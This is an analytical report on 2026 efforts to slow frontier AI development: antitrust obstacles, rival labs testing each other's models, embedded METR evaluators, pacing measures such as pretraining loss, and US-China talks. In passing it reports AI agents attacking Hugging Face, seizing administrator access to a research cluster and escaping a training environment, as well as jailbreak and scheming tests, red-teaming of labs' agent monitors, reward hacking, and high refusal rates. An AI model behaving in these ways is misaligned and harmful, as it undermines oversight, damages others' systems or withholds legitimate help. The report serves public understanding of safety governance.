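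On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Stan reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They seek triple damages and a court order against the agreement. Their complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites no leaked emails or secret meetings. The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

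The case shows a problem with conditional promises, even though filing a lawsuit is easy and a court may well decide that general statements of support are too vague to form an agreement. "We will pause if you do" sounds very much like an offer, and a rival that answers "so will we" may have accepted it. Companies could reduce the legal risk by saying less to one another, but each would then have less reason to believe that the others would pause.

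US Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a bill with a limited antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, and Claims Journal cites a source who said the Banks–Schiff proposal had been included. In mid-September, any AI bill had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year, and President Trump was dismissing fears of AI catastrophe as "a hoax". As reported, the proposal covers sharing information, so even if it passed, it would probably not protect an agreement to pause.

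Others oppose any exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. Their suspicion is understandable, because a joint slowdown could also spare the leading companies from competing with one another. Most of the antitrust experts whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected a formal exemption. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another wanted the government to regulate AI development directly, because the major developers had shown they would not put safety first.

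Many of the experts preferred official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Developers could describe a specific pause, including what would trigger and end it, and get an answer before signing an agreement. But the letter would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing.

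Felstead notes that a law requiring developers to pause when their models reached a specified level of danger would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. No developer would have to pause first, since the rule would apply to every developer at once. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. An American law might not bind developers in other countries, and Anthropic's offer depends on some of them stopping too.

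## Rivals testing each other's models and admitting outside evaluators

Anthropic's offer to pause depends on developers being able to confirm that their rivals have paused too. Nobody can yet confirm this, but several developers have let outsiders check part of their work. In 2025, a rival's safety researchers tested models that were already publicly available. By October 2026, an independent team was working inside Anthropic on company equipment.

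### The 2025 exercise

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already public, so neither company had to reveal a product early. Each company's main concession was to relax some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

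OpenAI's tests fell into four groups.

| Test | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model keeps to its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 and further ahead of the rest |
| Jailbreaking | Whether it refuses harmful requests in disguise | Claude models somewhat behind o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Whether it invents facts | Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less and invented more |
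| Scheming | Whether it deceives people in pursuit of a goal | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Some of these results depend heavily on how OpenAI built the tests. In one instruction test, OpenAI reused prompts that human testers had designed to fool OpenAI's own models. This gave Claude an advantage, because the testers hadn't looked for its weak points.

For one jailbreaking test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. The Claude models were most vulnerable when a harmful request was reworded as a question about the past. An automated grader scored the Claude models slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. But OpenAI's researchers reviewed many of the errors and concluded that most of this gap came from the grader, which often misjudged tactful refusals. OpenAI published this conclusion along with the scores, even though it favored a rival.

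PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), self-preservation, whistleblowing, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs or biological weapons.

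OpenAI warned against strict comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and OpenAI had barely adapted its tests for Claude. The scenarios were also deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

The best argument for the exchange is that a rival tests for different things. Anthropic's tests covered areas outside OpenAI's usual priorities, including whistleblowing and what Anthropic called "bizarre behavior". But this kind of testing continues only while both companies want it to. Soon afterwards, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

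Testing public models also can't show how a company trained them or what its unreleased models are doing. Most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, so a rival testing OpenAI's public models would not have encountered it.

### One evaluator for several companies

If four companies all tested one another, they would need six agreements, each between direct competitors. With a common evaluator, they would need only four, and no company would have to show its unreleased models to a rival.

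METR, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR's role resembles that of the mutual auditor Alaga and Schuett proposed, except that METR had no power to order a pause.

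Companies could also leave without anyone announcing it. That probably made it easier to persuade them to join, but it weakens the evidence, because readers can't tell whether the published results cover every company that started or only those that were content to stay.

### Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also warn one another of risks without giving outsiders access to their models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their systems, threats to those systems, and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

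Companies have different incentives to share each of the three kinds of information. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so a company that reports one helps its rivals, loses little, and can expect useful warnings in return. A dangerous new capability is harder to report because, as in Ding's model, the warning can give away a lead. Antitrust law gives companies a further reason to leave out product plans and release dates.

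Sharing information in this way is useful, but it isn't verification, because other members can't tell whether a silent member has found nothing or has chosen not to disclose what it found. Members also can't use the agreement to learn what developers outside the Forum are doing.

### What OpenAI allowed METR to see

OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack illustrates the terms a company may set when it admits outsiders. Wijk and colleagues took no payment for their six-day investigation. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts and let them use an unusually large number of AI queries to analyse the transcripts.

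OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their visit, but it could redact anything else that wasn't public. The investigators could say whether the redactions had removed anything important, and the two sides negotiated how to describe what was missing. In response to OpenAI's comments on the draft, the investigators corrected errors and changed its "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". They disclosed these changes, but readers can't tell how alarming the report would have sounded without them.

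The investigation's limited scope mattered at least as much as the redactions. It mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, OpenAI's planned remedies and a later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that, by OpenAI's account, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster between 13 and 19 July. The outside investigators therefore studied the attack on another company closely, but not this later intrusion, which may have been more dangerous for OpenAI.

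There may be an innocent explanation, since three people had six days and OpenAI was still investigating. But a company that chooses the dates and questions can keep outsiders away from a problem without redacting anything. Platformer also notes that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail.

### Evaluators who stay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals, and called such access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

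A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. The team's six members had company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

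These terms were a clear improvement on earlier ones. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could edit the summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block publication, although Anthropic made no redactions.

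| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | The company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1 before release | The model for ten business days, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | Could review and edit |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | Anthropic's internal report | Could veto or redact |
| Visit to OpenAI, with Redwood Research | Over a thousand transcripts from one incident | Could redact non-public information |
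| Assessment of Anthropic's pace, published in November | A private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

Deeper access also lets evaluators test how a company supervises the AI agents that work for it. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026. One person each from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities in systems that the companies rely on to catch misbehaving agents, and testing a finished model would not have revealed them.

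### Measuring the pace of progress

An agreement to slow AI development requires a way to measure its speed, and in November METR published its first attempt to measure this from inside a company. Anthropic had said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version instead gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

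METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The two versions don't contradict each other, but they leave quite different impressions, and only someone who had read both could have noticed the difference.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

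The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, since a report explaining how one company doubled its speed could accelerate the race it was meant to slow. But it also means that companies can most easily justify withholding the evidence most relevant to pacing.

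For a pacing agreement, rivals might need only a trusted verdict on whether a company is keeping to the limit, without details of how its training works. Clifton's proposal for rival AI systems relies on the same idea, with copies inspecting each other and reporting only what the deal requires.

### How often do evaluators have to catch a cheat?

Evaluators who stay can deter cheating without being especially observant. In the earlier example of a joint pause, a company earns 3 a month by honouring the pause, 5 by cheating in secret and 1 once the others find out. With the same discount factor of 0.9, honouring the pause for ever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and racing for ever is worth 10.

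Now suppose the evaluators have a probability q of discovering a violation in any month. If V is the value of cheating until they do, then

V = 5 + 0.9 × [(1 − q)V + 10q].

Honouring the pause is at least as good as breaking it when V is no more than 30. For that, q, the chance of discovery each month, must be at least 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

At that rate, a violation would last nine months on average. If the company knew it had nine months before anyone could notice, it would cheat, because the pause holds under a fixed delay only if that delay is six months or less. Uncertainty about the timing helps because the evaluators might discover the violation in the first month. This is a reason to prefer evaluators who are always present to tests that a company can anticipate.

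The calculation assumes that rivals hear about a violation as soon as the evaluators find it. A company that can delay publication or redact the finding stays at 5 for more months. So a pacing agreement would need to let evaluators tell the other parties about a breach immediately, even if they have to keep the details secret.

### Who pays, and who can end it

METR is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. It doesn't depend on fees from the companies it assesses, which removes one conflict of interest. But METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to models and tokens (credits for running them), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw that support.

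In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the standards that apply to accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

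The charge of closeness is fair, but METR has still criticized work it reviewed. In May, METR (2026) wrote that a section of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. That is encouraging, though neither side had much to lose. A finding that should stop a valuable model's release would be a much harder test, and a company that expected one could choose a friendlier evaluator.

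The objection about authority is stronger. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank can't send its supervisor away, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic can end its access. Amodei has since proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal legislation, which could remove this weakness if the law also protected their access.

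An evaluator that works with several rivals also creates a new risk, because it holds secrets from all of them. METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

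### Claims that nobody can yet check

Even evaluators with full access and legal protection can verify only commitments that a company has stated clearly. Many developers' safety policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and a commitment worded that way is very hard to break.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators who visited OpenAI, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. She proposes making the evidence itself public so that outside researchers can argue about it and develop standards. This proposal is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's redactions.

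An evaluator with access to a company's computers can check whether a large training run is under way, how much computing power it uses, and whether anyone has turned off the monitoring. These facts are easier to check than whether a model is safe, and they don't establish that it is, but they are most of what a rival would need to know before agreeing to slow down.

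## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI together

Evaluators inside a company can check whether it is keeping to a limit only after someone has set one. Between July and December 2026, the leading American developers went from saying that they might one day need to slow down to arguing over how to measure their speed, but they had still not agreed on a limit.

### The employees' statement

On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research might soon be automated, and that AI could then outpace people's ability to understand or control it. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow them all at once. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace.

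The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause. People who disagreed about whether it was time to slow down could therefore all sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he signed because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

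A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The blogger Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early estimate that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small, but the signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was the one notable absence.

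OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within a day. OpenAI wrote only that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement was far too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent, and that a bridge with that kind of safety record would be closed immediately. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is vague but thinks this was the right choice, because stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

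### Amodei's case for slowing down now

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the statement he had signed by calling for an immediate slowdown. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

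Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period were too weak to deceive or hack anyone, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spend it on alignment.

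It is unclear whether a delay of a year or two would be enough. In Gan's simulation of three laboratories, the best joint policy lengthened the dangerous period from 18 months to 69, a delay of more than four years. But AI agents also speed up safety research, so a year of it may now achieve more than it once did.

The plan has three steps. First, each company admits embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, but he does not want to halt training.

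### How rivals and the White House responded

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Altman also told the UN Security Council that month that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. OpenAI was already holding safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but such talks need not include any agreement on pace.

President Trump was less receptive. He had called fears of AI catastrophe a hoax, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he also opposed the kind of cooperation Amodei's third step requires. According to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026), his vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

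### The White House Accord

That preference led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies at the meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page voluntary pledge.

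The companies promised four layers of controls and audits for their most advanced models: internal controls, internal audits, external audits, and oversight by the company's board. The Accord is "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), so a company that breaks it faces no penalty. The White House left open the possibility of making it law later.

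None of these commitments limits the pace of development, so a company could pass every audit and still train its next model as fast as its computers allowed. Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The Accord could still help a later agreement on pace, because external auditors who already know a company's systems could check whether it was keeping to a limit. Amodei says the Accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But it barely changes the incentives to race. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a fine of 3 was enough to make cooperation the better choice, whereas the Accord's only penalty is bad publicity.

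### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei published an early outline of legislation with five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Their models and practices undergo testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside each company.
4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The industry paces the frontier of AI.

The first three would mostly produce information, while the last two would slow development. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. If the first generation takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the second takes six months, the third three months and the fourth six weeks. If people need three months to test a generation properly, they fall behind at the fourth and further behind with each one after that. A speed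 limit could require at least three months between generations.

A law would also avoid the antitrust risk of a voluntary agreement, and no company would have to go first. Amodei still considers a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

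In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for the choice between pacing and stopping, because a few months between model generations would not be enough if alignment turns out to be much harder than Amodei expects.

Amodei says that Anthropic has begun to follow the outline voluntarily. It has let in embedded evaluators, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three figures for the public to follow: how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A limit on AI-led research would be hard to enforce without a figure like the first, though publishing these figures does not itself slow development.

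### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different arrangement, in which developers would agree on how far the most capable AI may exceed human ability. They would loosen this limit as safety methods improved and people became more capable themselves. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The two wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

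OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It proposes that developers train up to the first threshold, wait until people can monitor AI behaviour well enough, and then continue to the next. This resembles the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed, except that developers would stop at a measured level of ability rather than after a model fails a safety test.

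Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, because a movable limit can still restrain developers if the conditions for moving it are strict and someone independent decides whether they have been met. But OpenAI has not yet proposed strict conditions or an independent judge.

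A ceiling also affects competitors differently from a speed limit. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B when it reaches the ceiling, and has to wait there a year until monitoring is good enough. B reaches the ceiling halfway through that year, so A has no lead when the ceiling rises. If both companies had to work at half speed instead, A would stay ahead, and B would need a year to reach A's present position.

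So a leader should prefer a speed limit and a follower should prefer a ceiling. Karpf considers Anthropic the current leader, and Anthropic has put more emphasis on speed limits, though that may be a coincidence. The choice between the two also matters for safety, because in the racing model closely matched teams take the greatest risks. A ceiling could leave several companies level, each eager to be first once the ceiling rises.

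### Perplexity

OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to guess the next word or part of a word. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had proposed using it on 22 November, when he published OpenAI's scores.

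Suppose a model predicts a text one fragment at a time, and gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three fragments that actually come next. The product is 1/64, the same as if it had given each fragment a probability of 1/4. Its perplexity is therefore 4, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as somebody guessing among four equally likely options. A better model that gave each fragment a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

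Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. In this example, the loss falls from ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A model that predicted every fragment with certainty would have a loss of 0.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Perplexity thus fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability the model gave to the correct next fragment rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Because such a small change in loss accompanied such a large gain in ability, an agreement would have to specify the limit to at least two decimal places.

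Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Once a model gets full marks on an exam, the exam can't measure further progress, but the model can nearly always get better at predicting some text. A developer also knows the loss before it has turned the model into a finished product, so a limit could apply early.

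### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward it for good results. Kaplan compared loss with an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses. The Japanese news report *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives these figures for four OpenAI models.

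| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Similarly, index scores rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss.

A company can also change its model's loss by adjusting its training or the format of the test. Under a ceiling, it would want its model to look worse than it is. For example, it could omit the kind of code in the test from pretraining and let the model improve at everything else.

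Even honest companies could not currently use a single number, because each measures loss on its own private code. The same model will get a lower loss on more repetitive code, which is easier to predict. According to oaoage, Kaplan says that outsiders can compare how steeply the companies' loss curves fall, but not their levels. An independent body could solve this by keeping one secret text for all companies, provided none of them could train on it.

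Kaplan's remaining concern is that a ceiling on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for high scores can learn to cheat to get them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that developers could use the wait to find better training methods. Progress would then jump when the ceiling rose.

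These are strong objections to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose that. Kaplan himself says the common limits would rest on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan also wants several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. So the two companies' positions are closer than their exchange might suggest.

Using several measures raises the question of how many a company must exceed before it has to stop. If exceeding one is enough, a badly designed measure could halt every company unnecessarily. If a company has to exceed them all, it can carry on by keeping just one low.

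### Limiting computing power instead

Another option is to limit the inputs to AI development. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest restricting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Evaluators can measure computing power more easily than intelligence, but companies would have a reason to relabel their work, for example by describing a large training run as safety research.

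Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather have a definition that counts too much than one that counts too little. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because they think companies should be free to use their remaining computing power on safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would consider dropping the exemptions for safety and product work if these proved too hard to police.

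Companies could still speed up under a fixed allowance, however, by finding better methods. If these halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, a company could achieve twice as much as the year before with the same allowance. To hold the pace steady, regulators would have to keep halving the allowance, and they would need to know about the new methods, which companies guard closely.

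### Who benefits from a slower race?

The companies that want to slow frontier AI development are also leading it. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had just reported two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. A joint slowdown would preserve Anthropic's lead and save money it would otherwise spend on competing. Rules that suited the largest companies could also keep new ones out, and customers would pay more for slower progress.

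Amodei can reply that he has asked for a law and for evaluators with access to his own company, whereas a cartel would prefer secrecy. A proposal can also benefit its author and still reduce the risk. In the racing model, for example, both teams gain when neither cuts safety. The objection is stronger as an argument about who should write the rules. If Anthropic and OpenAI set the limits themselves, they will probably choose ones they find acceptable.

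In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of companies and governments. The assembly would have no commercial interest in the result, but it could not enforce its decisions, so governments would have to agree to carry them out. Its members would also depend on experts, many of whom work for the companies. The assembly seems better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable than to setting a limit on loss.

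### Developers outside the deal

Any agreement among the leading companies also has to deal with developers that don't join. Suppose an outsider is nine months behind the members, and the members agree to work at half speed. The outsider gains half a month on them every month and catches up after 18 months. By then, the members have delayed their progress by only nine months. They would need two years at half speed to gain the extra year that Amodei wants, and the outsider would overtake them before then.

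This calculation is pessimistic, because developers that are behind often learn from the leaders and would slow down somewhat if the leaders did. But it suggests that a pact among a few companies can gain only about as much time as their lead over other developers, after which the pact has to include those developers or end.

Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, are especially difficult to include because they can't withdraw a model once people have copies. A limit on pretraining loss also wouldn't stop others from making such a model more capable through reinforcement learning.

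These developers have their own reasons for concern. Shortly before the employees' statement, other companies signed an open letter defending open-weight models. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign. In a separate position, Anthropic warned of misuse and of models from authoritarian governments, and called for a crackdown on large-scale copying of models' abilities using their answers. It added that it had never advocated banning open-weight models. A small developer might still suspect that rules for frontier models would one day apply to everyone.

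One answer is to apply the limit only to models above a certain level of capability. Small developers would be unrestricted until they approached that level, so they could catch up with the leaders. That makes the rule fairer to newcomers but gives the leaders less reason to accept it. OpenAI said in July that it wanted the open-source community to help develop the tools for pacing. Its involvement might at least reveal such conflicts early.

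### What a delay would cost

Slower progress also means people wait longer for the benefits of AI. Amodei takes this delay seriously. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on the size of the risk. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, a catastrophe would destroy all of them, and slowing down would lose one year's worth. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1/50, or two percentage points. Amodei hopes for a much larger reduction. On these assumptions, somebody who thinks the risk is already below 2 per cent should reject the delay even if it would eliminate the risk.

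This way of counting gives a year of benefits the same weight whoever receives it. A delay would be fatal for someone who will die next year without a new treatment, while most of the people the delay might protect are younger or not yet born. Pacing could reduce this conflict if it slowed only the most capable general systems and let people keep using existing ones for medical research.

### Are the companies sincere?

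In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei is very concerned about the pace of AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

It is hard to tell whether a company that races while calling for a joint slowdown is sincere. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who wants everyone to cooperate still does better by defecting until the others are bound to cooperate. A sincere company may therefore race, just as an insincere one would. A stock market listing makes a later slowdown more painful, since new shareholders will have paid for rapid growth.

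Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves, which developers normally keep secret and which give rivals some idea of how fast each company is improving. OpenAI also says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". A leading company would give a much stronger sign by supporting a specific limit that would stop its own next model.

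### What has slowed so far

OpenAI's pauses are the clearest cases of an actual slowdown. Altman said in July that the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to interrupt training. OpenAI paused again in September after an AI agent escaped from the isolated environment where the company was training it. OpenAI decided on both pauses alone, in response to problems with its own models. A company with no interest in slowing AI development might have done the same, because training a model that breaks out of its environment is bad for business.

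The industry as a whole shows little sign of having slowed. When Anthropic published its three measures of pace, it wrote that it would expect the figures to change if companies began to coordinate. By early December, Amodei's legislation was still an outline and OpenAI's first limit still had no number. If the two companies keep publishing their loss curves, outsiders will be able to see whether pretraining progress slows, but not whether the companies have shifted their efforts to reinforcement learning instead.

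## Agreement between the United States and China

A pact among American AI companies can gain only about as much time as their lead over developers outside it, and the closest of these are Chinese. Anthropic describes China's laboratories as "not far behind". People who oppose slowing down often give this as their reason. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would address this objection if each could verify that the other was complying. So far the two governments have agreed to keep talking and to open a channel for reporting accidents.

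### The incident hotline

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's terms, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), are almost identical but refer to AI. President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But the difference could matter if an ordinary AI system caused an accident and one side thought the agreement didn't cover it.

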